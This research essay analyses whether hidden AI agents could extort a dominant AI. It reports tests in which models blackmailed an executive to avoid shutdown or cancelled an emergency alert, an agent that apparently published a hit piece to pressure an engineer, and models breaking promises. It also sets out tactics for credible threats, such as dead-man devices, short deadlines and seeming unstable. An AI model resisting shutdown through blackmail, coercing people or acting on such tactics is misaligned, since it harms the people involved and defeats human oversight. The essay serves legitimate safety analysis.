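JADEPUFFER doesn't show whether a model would choose extortion without being told to. Anthropic had tested this a year earlier, in June 2025, with 16 models from several developers. In the test, which the legal scholar Peter Salib describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. Many versions gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues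 had already failed to change his mind.

Most models then threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown, which is extortion in the full sense. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. No model blackmailed anyone in control runs without the threat of replacement.

In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Salib reports that the models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average. They also behaved badly at high rates when they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared their aims, so the bad behavior did not require a conflict between goals.

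The rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic deliberately left the models few options besides harming someone or accepting the shutdown, and Salib agrees that many would have tried persuasion first if the emails hadn't ruled it out.

The models may also have realised that the situation was fake. When Anthropic prompted them to consider this, they blackmailed less in the runs where they said they suspected a test. Salib concludes that they might behave worse in the real world. That is possible, but those runs may have differed in other ways, and the comparison can't show what a model would do on a real server.

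Anthropic's later explanation for the blackmail gives another reason to doubt that the models wanted to survive. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared it to act as an agent. They think it treated Kyle's emails as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

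If this is right, the blackmail is only weak evidence that an agent would have a lasting drive to keep plotting for years on a hidden server. It is still evidence of danger, because a residual agent facing deletion by its successor would be in much the same situation as the AI in the test and might respond the same way.

According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic claims that its newer models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, have stopped blackmailing in this test. A perfect score can mislead, though, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

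Their experiments on the older Claude Sonnet 4 suggest why. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and seemed to carry over better to new situations.

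These improvements don't apply to older open-weight models already in circulation, such as DeepSeek-R1. A residual agent might well run on a model of that generation.

Models now behave better in the blackmail test, but some related problems remain. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers in other simulations and found some that secretly changed code or coached people to disclose confidential information. They caution that their rates are only rough estimates because they searched for failures on purpose. None of the four failures they highlight is extortion, but a rogue agent would have to work secretly against its operator before it could extort anyone.

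### Has an agent pressured a real person on its own initiative?

The best candidate for extortion by an AI agent is the case of an agent that published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected its code. Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. Shambaugh writes that he later heard from the agent's anonymous operator in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), preserved by the AI Incident Database.

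The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared. The operator also reported usually answering the agent's questions in five to ten words, and often telling it to respond without asking. A file describing the agent's personality included an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to harm anyone. The agent later published an apology.

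Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the article or prompted it by hand. He did not have access to the agent's full activity logs. If the first explanation is right, an agent has tried to pressure a real person on its own initiative, though without making a threat first.

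No confirmed case combines a real threat with an agent that chose to make it. JADEPUFFER made a real demand, but it may have been following a person's orders. In Anthropic's tests, models chose blackmail themselves, but the man they threatened was fictional. None of the victims was a dominant AI, which would probably have fixed the old software flaws that JADEPUFFER exploited. Threatening to reveal an affair would also be useless against a dominant AI, unless the people who controlled it had secrets.

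## When would threatening a much stronger AI pay?

An agent that can do real damage may still have no good reason to threaten anyone, since carrying out the threat after the target refuses only leaves the agent worse off. In Baumann's button example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can spend $500 to destroy his $10,000. In a fuller essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann judges such a threat by three ratios.

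- **The threatener's possible gain, divided by its possible loss.** Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if she has to press the button, which gives 2.
- **What the target saves by refusing a bluff, divided by what it loses by refusing a genuine threat.** Both are measured against paying. Bob saves $1,000 or loses a further $9,000, which gives about 0.11.
- **The harm to the target, divided by the cost to the threatener.** Here that is $10,000 over $500, or 20.

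Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, the first ratio would fall to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, the second would rise to 9, and Bob might as well refuse and risk her pressing it. During the Cold War, either superpower could have demanded money under threat of a nuclear strike, but each had far too much to lose.

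Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats this as equivalent to a game in which only Alice has a button and pressing it costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Her first ratio drops from 2 to 0.4, and the third drops from 20 to 4.4. The second moves slightly in her favour, from 0.11 to 0.10, because Bob's retaliation also hurts Bob. The threat no longer works by Baumann's test.

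If both sides value the payment equally, the third condition follows from the first two. The first condition then means that the attack costs less than the demand, and the second means that the harm is more than twice the demand, so the harm must be more than twice the cost. The third condition is also hard to apply when the two sides have no common unit, as when one AI values computing power and the other values human lives.

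The thresholds are rules of thumb, as Baumann says. If Alice always follows through, she gains on average from making the threat when the chance that Bob gives in is above one in three. Once Bob has his button, that chance must be above 71%. So extortion is still possible despite the counterthreat, but Alice has to be much surer that Bob will give in.

### What would a dominant system save by paying?

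Bob can't stop Alice from reaching her button, but a dominant system might find the weaker agent first. The model below adds that possibility. It is an illustration with made-up numbers and does not come from the literature.

An agent threatens to do harm H unless it receives D. The dominant system has a chance s of intercepting the agent in time. If interception fails and the system has refused to pay, the agent follows through with probability f. Paying also has a hidden cost, R, which is the cost of the later threats that a payment invites. Paying is cheaper than refusing when:

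D + R < (1 − s) × f × H

The right-hand side is the average harm from refusing. Suppose H is 1,000, the system intercepts 95% of such threats, and the agent follows through half the time. The average harm is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25, so giving in to a demand of 10 is better than refusing if giving in has no further consequences. But if it brings two more demands of 10, R is 20, the total loss is 30, and refusing is better.

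R may well be the largest term for a dominant system. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an essay on how threats work in groups of different sizes, argues that a single target facing many possible extortionists has reason to resist even if it suffers great harm. The essay adds that the extortionists have less reason to carry out their threats, because they have no other targets to impress. That second point seems to overlook repeated threats. An agent that plans to threaten the same target again could carry out its first threat to make the next one believable.

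Better interception helps, but the agent still has leverage if the harm is large enough. If H is 100,000 and the system intercepts 99% of threats, the average harm from refusing is 0.01 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 500, so a demand of 10 is worth paying unless R exceeds 490. To reduce the average harm to 10, the system would have to intercept 99.98% of such threats.

However, an agent can't choose H freely, because a bigger attack usually takes more hardware and preparation, which makes the agent easier to find. Baumann also notes that a bigger threat tends to require more from the threatener, and leaves open how large a threat an extortionist would choose.

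However, an agent can claim a large H without being able to cause it. Even an agent running on one rented server can threaten to kill a billion people. If the dominant system gave every such claim the same small chance of being true, the agent that exaggerated most would have the most leverage. The system has to judge each claim separately and give less credence to extravagant ones.

The chance of follow-through matters as much as the harm, because at f = 0 even an enormous H produces no leverage. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) also shows, in a formal model, that a threatener who cannot commit, and who would lose by carrying out the threat, cannot extract any money.

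Follow-through also limits how much an extortionist can ask for. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies Reinhard Selten's model of kidnapping to ransomware. In this model, a low counter-offer carries some risk that the criminal will destroy the files, which Selten calls irrational aggression. Without that risk, the criminal's best ransom is zero, because the victim knows the criminal would rather take a small offer than nothing. If offering nothing carries a 50% risk and the police never catch anyone, the best ransom is a third of what the files are worth to the victim. An AI agent might therefore profit from seeming a little unstable.

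### What does the weaker agent have to lose?

The agent has to weigh the chance of payment against the cost of a refusal. Let p be the chance that the dominant system pays, c the agent's cost of following through, and L whatever else a refusal costs the agent, such as being hunted down. Threatening pays on average when:

p × D > (1 − p) × (f × c + L)

Suppose a weaker agent demands something worth 10, loses 2 if it carries out its threat, and carries it out after half of refusals. If that is its only possible loss, it loses 1 on average per refusal, and the threat is worth making if the chance that the stronger AI gives in exceeds 1/11, about 9%. If the agent also loses 50 every time it is refused, that chance must exceed 51/61, about 84%.

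L depends on what would have happened if the agent had kept quiet. An agent that could have gone on running safely, and values that at 50, risks the full 50. An agent that already expects a 90% chance of deletion risks only 5, so it needs a 37.5% chance of payment. An agent certain of deletion risks nothing, so the chance it needs falls back to 1/11.

An agent that expects deletion anyway is therefore hard to deter with punishment. It still gains nothing from threatening a system that is certain to refuse, because then p is zero. But this deters the agent only if it believes the system will refuse, and even a small doubt is enough to make the threat worth trying.

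Experiments with current models give some idea of how an AI behaves when it has little left to lose. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost to both other models. When a deadline made defeat final, it won 75% of its games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one. In one game with a deadline, it acknowledged that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

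This fits the calculation, though GPT-5.2 was losing a game and did not face deletion. In the game, it also commanded a nuclear superpower, which gave it far more power than an AI on a rented server would have.

Payne also found that opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of those threats and often failed to carry them out, so its opponents learned to discount them. Some opponents might have de-escalated anyway, so the share that gave in because of a threat may be lower than 27%.

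*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested threats between agents with far less at stake. Two agents had to agree on a meeting time, and the researchers told one of them to use coercion. It got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. However, up to 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. That share may be too high, because these negotiations had a lower turn limit.

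If these rates carried over to extortion, the odds would favor a threat from an agent with nothing to lose, but not from one with 50 to lose. But the opponents in both experiments were roughly equals. Smith and colleagues also tested a less equal relationship, in which one agent needed another's approval for a piece of work. Telling the first agent to coerce its reviewer raised the approval rate by only about 6 percentage points. Reviewers who rejected the work after a threat usually named the coercion and said it had not affected their decision. A dominant system is more like the reviewer than like the other party to a meeting, so a weaker agent should probably expect the lower success rate.

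Whether extortion is worthwhile also depends on how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails. Cartwright and colleagues adapt a second model, from research on terrorist hostage-taking, in which a criminal gains C from a successful attack and loses F from a failed one. The criminal gives up only if defences stop at least C / (C + F) of attacks. If the criminal gains 10 from a success and loses 0.1 from a failure, defences have to stop 99% of attacks. If the loss is 50, they have to stop only about 17%.

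Ransomware is close to the first case, because sending another batch of fraudulent emails costs almost nothing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI gets better at hacking and defences don't improve as much, extortion could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. A residual agent facing a dominant system might be closer to the second case, since one failed break-in could reveal where it is running. Tracing an attack back to the agent would then deter it far more than only blocking the attack.

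### Does it help to be one of many?

A single weak agent may have almost no chance against a dominant system, but there could be many such agents. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of getting an attack past the system's defences, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (the same calculation as for hiding).

Here too, copies of one model may be far from independent. Suppose the 100 agents belong to ten families of ten, and all members of a family succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success falls to about 10%. If all 100 agents succeed or fail together, it is 1%.

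That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the average number of successful attacks is one in every case. Identical agents usually all fail, but one time in a hundred they all succeed. A dominant system that could repair one ruined waterworks but not a hundred might prefer to face varied agents.

The number of agents also affects whether the system should pay. In the earlier case, the system loses 500 on average if it refuses, and the agent demands 10. If paying the first agent prompts 99 others to make the same demand, the system pays 1,000 in total, so it should refuse. But this holds only if refusing deters the other 99. If all 100 make their threats regardless, the system still loses only 1,000 by paying them all, compared with 50,000 on average by refusing them all.

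The usual argument against paying ransom depends on other extortionists seeing a refusal and being discouraged by it. Hidden agents may not hear of a refusal in time, or may hear of it and think their own threat is more convincing.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists try to outbid one another with worse threats against the same target. The target can't satisfy all of them, so some extortionists would be more likely to carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions would not work very well, because a target facing many threats has more reason to adopt a policy of never giving in.

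A participant in an online forum has proposed a simple game that pits many weak AIs against one advanced AI, with each side trying to steal the other's coins. Each of N weak AIs has a chance p of stealing one coin, and the advanced AI has a chance q of stealing C coins. On average, the weak side takes N × p coins and the advanced AI takes C × q. If p is 1%, q is 50% and C is 10, the weak side needs more than 500 AIs to come out ahead. The participant concludes that neither the more numerous side nor the more capable side always wins.

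Average results are the right measure for a war of theft but not for extortion, because an extortionist with a terrible enough threat may need to succeed only once. A side with 100 weak AIs would take one coin for every five it lost, but it would still have a 63% chance of at least one success each round.

The forum game also assumes both sides can see every attempted theft. Its inventor thinks hidden information would favour the advanced AI, which could set elaborate traps. Symantec needed no superhuman ability to fool the operators of an attack tool with a decoy, so a dominant system could presumably fool many weak agents with fake targets.

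### What if payment doesn't end the matter?

The payment formula leaves out the chance that an agent might attack even after being paid, through malice or a mistake. Even an honest agent may be unable to guarantee that its copies won't attack. Suppose the agent from the first calculation follows through 50% of the time after a refusal and 40% of the time after a payment. Paying then prevents an average harm of only 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5, so a demand of 10 is no longer worth meeting. Paying would have helped JADEPUFFER's first victim even less, because the agent had discarded the key.

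Cartwright and colleagues find that ransomware criminals benefit from a reputation for returning files to everyone who pays and destroying the files of those who don't. A residual agent making its first demand has no such reputation, and it might struggle to build one while staying hidden, because others need some identity to attach the reputation to.

The agent could also make further demands after being paid. Shavell and Spier study a threatener who would benefit from carrying out the threat and cannot promise to stop after a payment. If the game has a fixed end, the victim never pays and the threatener carries out the threat. If the game can go on forever, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the threatener holds off because it expects the next one. The old model that wants computing power every month is demanding such a stream, so D should include all the months to come. The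 model could also use the computing power to prepare a worse threat, which would raise H.

The dominant system can benefit from stalling. Suppose that pretending to negotiate for a week raises its chance of intercepting the attack from 95% to 99%. The average harm from refusing then falls from 25 to 5, so the system no longer has reason to pay 10. A weaker agent would therefore want to set a short deadline, as ransomware gangs do.

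The hardest problem is that neither side knows the numbers. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) describes a similar game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts the outcome or punishes. Ellsberg concludes that successful blackmail is an art and not a matter of logic alone, because the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. When H is 100,000, raising the estimate of s from 99% to 99.9% cuts the average harm from 500 to 50. Nobody today could estimate a dominant system's chance of interception anywhere near that precisely.

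Misjudgements of this kind can turn a threat into an attack. In Selten's kidnapping game, the criminal knows exactly what the files are worth, so any victim it attacks can afford the ransom and gets the files back. Cartwright and colleagues show that when the criminal doesn't know this and some victims would pay far more than others, the most profitable ransom may be one that only those victims will pay, and the rest lose their files.

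A weak agent that couldn't tell whether the dominant system cared about people would have a similar problem. It might demand what a protective system would concede, and discover too late that it was dealing with an indifferent one. It might also think that the system catches 95% of threateners when the real figure is 99.9%, and make a demand that the system has no reason to meet. The dominant system could try to prevent this by announcing its true interception rate, but a system that caught only half of all threateners would also have good reason to announce 99.9%.

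## Can AI agents make threats and promises they cannot take back?

Extortion requires credible promises as well as a credible threat. The old model on its rented servers has to convince the dominant system that it will attack the waterworks if the system refuses and stop if the system pays. The dominant system has to convince the old model that it won't delete the model a week after paying.

Each of these commitments requires one side to do something it will later have a reason not to do. The old model gains nothing by attacking after a refusal, and it could ask for more after a payment. Once the dominant system had paid, it would save itself trouble by finding and deleting the model.

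A target has little reason to meet a demand if it doubts the extorter's promise to stop, and JADEPUFFER's first victim had no reason to pay. The weaker agent also has less reason to make a demand if it doubts that the dominant system will show restraint, unless it wants something it can use before the dominant system finds it.

### How could software tie its own hands?

An agent written as ordinary code could show that code to its target. If the code opens the valves when the target hasn't paid within seven days, the target can see that the threat is real, as long as the agent is running that code.

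Today's agents run on language models, whose weights contain no line specifying what the agent will do if its demand is refused. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) contrasts program code, which others can inspect and test, with the opaque weights of a neural network.

Training can create a weaker kind of commitment. Someone with a model's weights could reward it for attacking whenever a target refuses its demands, until it does so reliably in tests. But the same person could later train this behavior away. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rival states about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Training that makes a model attack may be just as easy to undo.

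An agent can make its threat most binding by handing the attack over to an automatic device that it can't call off. Patell and Guest see a structural precedent for automatic punishment in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A complaint by any party started a countdown, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

If the device waits for an order to attack, the dominant system can try to block the order. If it attacks unless it receives an all-clear every day, blocking its messages or deleting the agent triggers the attack. But a power cut or a broken cable would also trigger it, so the waterworks could be lost even though both sides kept their word. The device also has to detect whether the target has paid, and a stronger system might forge a receipt.

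Some commitments fail simply because the agent lacks the means to keep them, as *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can threaten to attack next Friday, then have no way of knowing on Friday that it made the threat.

### What happens when programs can read each other?

The theory of readable programs mostly concerns cooperation. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

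In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which two players submit programs instead of choosing actions themselves. Each program can read the other before it acts. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CliqueBot, one of Tennenholtz's programs. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

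CliqueBot is brittle because it defects if the other program's code differs from its own by even one character. A later program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and others showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's.

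Actual programs have done much worse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's code. Attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played randomly. Proof-based cooperation has worked only for programs written in a logic built for the purpose.

### Does readable code decide who gives in?

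Code that can prove an agent will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a threat. The game below uses the numbers from the earlier examples: a demand of 10, a harm of 1,000 and a loss of 2 to the threatener for following through. It leaves out interception and, like the payment model, is only an illustration.

| | The dominant system pays if threatened | The dominant system always refuses |
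|---|---|---|
| **The weaker agent commits to attack if refused** | Agent +10, system −10 | Agent −2, system −1,000 |
| **The weaker agent makes no threat** | Agent 0, system 0 | Agent 0, system 0 |

Payment is a stable outcome because the agent would get 0 instead of 10 if it withdrew its threat, and the system would lose 1,000 instead of 10 if it refused. Another stable outcome is that the agent makes no threat and the system would refuse any threat it received. The agent would then lose 2 by making a threat, and the system would gain nothing by becoming willing to pay.

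If both sides commit, they end up in the top right corner and neither can back out. The agent loses 2, the system loses 1,000 and the city loses its water, although both sides would have preferred that the system pay.

The table also shows that once the agent has made its choice, refusing never leaves the system better off. If the agent has committed to its threat, refusing leaves the system 990 worse off than paying, and if the agent has stayed silent, refusing makes no difference. A policy of refusal is useful only if the agent learns of it before choosing and stays silent as a result.

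Readable code doesn't remove either of the two stable outcomes, payment and silence. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any stable pair of definite actions in the original game is also stable when the players submit programs, because a player can always submit a program that ignores what it reads. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers agents that can simulate each other perfectly and likewise finds no obvious solution.

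More sophisticated programs have the same problem. For example, the agent's program might threaten only if the system would pay, while the system's program pays only if the agent would otherwise attack. Both programs behave as written if the agent threatens and the system pays, but also if the agent makes no threat and the system pays nothing. Glass describes the same problem with the rule "share if and only if the other would share with me", which two players can satisfy by both sharing or by both taking everything.

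### Why would both sides rush to commit?

The outcome depends on who commits first and makes the other side aware of it. If the agent sees that the system can only refuse, it does best to make no threat. But the system does best to pay if it sees that the agent will certainly attack unless it is paid. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, named this problem the commitment race.

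Racing to commit first is dangerous because it rewards committing before thinking. An AI that takes time to study its opponent may find that the opponent has already committed, but an AI that commits immediately may bind itself against an opponent that has done the same.

The weaker agent can accept a higher risk of conflict than the system can. In the game above, the agent gains from committing to its threat as long as the chance of meeting a committed refuser is below 10/12, or about 83%. When the system would otherwise have to pay 10, it gains from committing to refuse only if the chance of meeting an agent that will attack anyway is below 1%, since 1% of the 1,000 it would lose in an attack is 10.

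These limits depend heavily on the circumstances. If the system intercepts 95% of attacks, it can accept a 20% chance of a clash. An agent that would be hunted down after a refusal has to be far more cautious. The race is most dangerous when the agent has nothing to lose and the system can't intercept its attack.

Committing to a threat years before the dominant system exists may not be enough to give a weaker agent an advantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions *updateless* decision-makers, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their situation. If the dominant system is updateless, it might disregard any evidence that makes a threat more credible, including proof of an old commitment. The weaker agent could also disregard evidence that the system will refuse, and it would then carry out the attack.

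### Does it help the weaker side to be easy to read?

The two sides can't inspect each other equally well. If the old model's weights are public, the dominant system could run copies of it to predict where it hides and to count how many of them attack after a refusal. The old model can't do the same, because it has presumably never seen the dominant system's weights and couldn't run them on a rented server if it had.

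Baumann reports an argument that the side that is worse at predicting the other may benefit, because it in effect moves first. The weaker agent can make a commitment that the dominant system can verify, so it can influence the system's choice. The dominant system may have committed to refusing, but the weaker agent can't see that, so it isn't deterred.

The argument helps only an agent that really would attack. If attacks can't be intercepted and there are no later threats to fear, a demand of 10 is worth meeting when more than 1% of the copies would follow through. An agent whose copies nearly always back down would do better if nobody could read it, because it could then bluff.

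The copies may also be a poor guide to the agent if someone has retrained it. The agent could offer its new weights for inspection, but the system could not easily confirm that the agent was running those weights.

Even when an agent's weights are unaltered, much of what determines its behaviour lies outside them. With a different personality file, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh might have let the matter drop. A dominant system that had only the weights wouldn't know the hidden agent's instructions, memory or tools, and might not even know that an automatic device existed. Any copies it ran might also suspect a test, as some models did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and behave differently because of it.

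Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well language models predict much simpler opponents. They collected 239 short programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

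A dominant system would presumably make far fewer mistakes than a model from 2025, but randomness would still limit it. If an agent decides by chance whether to attack, even a system that can read the agent perfectly can learn only the odds of an attack.

The dominant system could also commit first, by binding itself to refuse before any weaker agent makes a demand and publishing a small, readable program that handles all such demands. The weaker agent would still have to believe that no other part of the system could overrule that program. So being readable probably helps a weaker agent whose threat is genuine and whose exact setup the system can verify, but a hidden agent will rarely meet both conditions.

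### Do today's agents keep their word?

Several experiments have tested whether language models honour commitments, though none involved extortion. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed nine models in six one-off games. They told each model what it had publicly promised to do and let it choose its action in private. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each has a reason to order an expensive dish that the others will help pay for.

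On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2%. For most models, the written reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

Those figures warrant some caution because the researchers assigned the promises and told the models to maximise their own outcome. Shi and colleagues expect that models willing to break assigned promises would also break promises they chose themselves.

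Their companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the agents make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often agents broke their word varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where everyone's reward depended on the member who put in the least effort, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where an agent had to volunteer to give up some of its reward. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across the games.

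In the games where agents broke their word most often, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans. Not all of the breaches were selfish. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive one.

These results suggest that current models' threats deserve some scepticism. A model that breaks a promise when doing so benefits it may also drop a threat that would harm it to carry out. GPT-5.2 often dropped its threats in Payne's nuclear crises. But nobody could rely on a model to back down, since the same model can be almost perfectly honest in one game and almost never honest in another.

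Different models may also misunderstand each other. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as mere talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A weaker agent could make a serious threat to a system that treats such messages as mere talk.

Outside enforcement seems to work better than promises. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games that pit private gain against the common good. All six defected when they played once without help. The most effective remedies were contracts, which set payments for particular actions, and mediators, which players could let decide for them. Both need an enforcer, and it is hard to see who could enforce a contract against a dominant system.

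Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether agents cooperate when they can read each other's code. In ten runs of ten rounds, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's program from the previous round. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote the most programs meant to mislead or exploit, but did not substantially outscore their opponents.

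The researchers then simulated which types would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximisers took over. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee honest cooperation, even in games where both players could gain from it.

Duclaux and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in their own Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, where programs cooperated more when given more information about each other. But extortion differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma because the target would be better off if the other side had never made a threat. Information that makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable.

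### Can the stronger side promise to leave the agent alone?

The dominant system's promise may be the hardest to believe, since nobody is strong enough to punish it for breaking its word. Patell and Guest study a similar problem between states, asking how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival.

In a model of a country that promises restraint, an aggressive country keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Spending money in advance doesn't make the promise credible, because an aggressive country would spend it too and then attack once it had the upper hand. Suppose an old AI model demands 10 a month from the dominant system. Deleting the old AI would save the dominant system 1,200 over ten years, so a promise not to delete it would be credible only if the penalty for breaking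 that promise were at least 1,200.

Patell and Guest also note that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made vastly richer, and that a country's intentions can change when its leaders change. An AI system might change even more abruptly, by retraining itself or building a successor that had never promised anything.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals is to deposit something valuable with a third party. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest concede that a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force. That objection is much stronger in a unipolar world, because the dominant system could use force against any host. The host's best hope would be to destroy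 the chips before it lost control of them.

They also discuss weapons with built-in limits, such as missiles that disable themselves over certain territory. A dominant system could similarly build search tools that could not touch particular servers. But the old model would have to reveal which servers it was using, and it would lose its hiding place if the promise were false.

The agent could instead protect itself by keeping its ability to attack the waterworks if the dominant system attacked it. However, this undermines the agent's promise to stop, because the system would be paying for safety while the danger remained. If the agent gave up its weapon to prove its good faith, it would have nothing left to protect it. The likely result is an uneasy truce with regular payments, which either side could end at any time.

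Glass offers a more hopeful argument for restraint by the powerful. In his game, one player reads the other's written strategy and then decides whether to split a sum of money or take it all. The other player can do nothing about the decision. Claude Opus 4.6 judged what each of nine strategies would do. Strategies that shared with cooperative players did best, and the one that always took everything came last.

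But every strategy in this tournament played both roles. With a sum of 60, receiving one share was worth about as much as giving up five, so a reputation for sharing was useful. A dominant system that expected to stay dominant would not expect to play the weaker role. It would have this reason for restraint only if it thought it might one day meet something stronger, or another powerful system that cared how it had treated weaker ones.

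The promise may not need to be very convincing, though. Patell and Guest argue that rivals unsure of American intentions may need only some reassurance to refrain from preventive war. Likewise, an agent that expects deletion anyway might accept a promise it only half believes.

Being able to make such promises also carries a risk. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States could bind itself, its adversaries might coerce it into making particular commitments. The same could happen to a dominant AI. Agents gain little by extorting a promise to leave them running if the AI can't make that promise credible, but once it can, every residual agent has something new to demand. Patell and Guest suggest that researchers focus on commitment methods that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. For a dominant AI, this might mean being able to promise safety to agents that come forward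 peacefully, but not to those that make threats.

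## How does bargaining between unequal AI agents differ from bargaining between humans?

Almost everything known about extortion comes from cases of people threatening other people. Negotiators rely on the fact that a kidnapper has one body, usually wants money and would rather stay out of prison. An AI agent may have no body, may want something other than money and may not mind being deleted.

Suppose a kidnapper and the old model each demand 10 from the dominant system and threaten it with a loss of 1,000. The kidnapper holds an engineer whom the system wants back. The old model has 1,000 copies on hidden servers, and every copy knows of the same flaw in the waterworks' software. The total loss would be 1,000 however many copies attacked, because they can wreck the waterworks only once.

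### What does the payment buy?

If the kidnapper takes the money and releases the engineer, the threat is over. The kidnapper would have to seize somebody else to make another demand. The payment may encourage other kidnappers, but each of them would also need a hostage.

A copy that receives the 10 has nothing comparable to give back. It still knows about the flaw, and so do the other 999. Whether its promise binds the others depends on how the copies are organised. If all 1,000 obey one coordinator, a single payment can buy off the whole group, much as paying a gang's leader might. Copies that have lost contact with the others are not bound, because they never heard of the deal.

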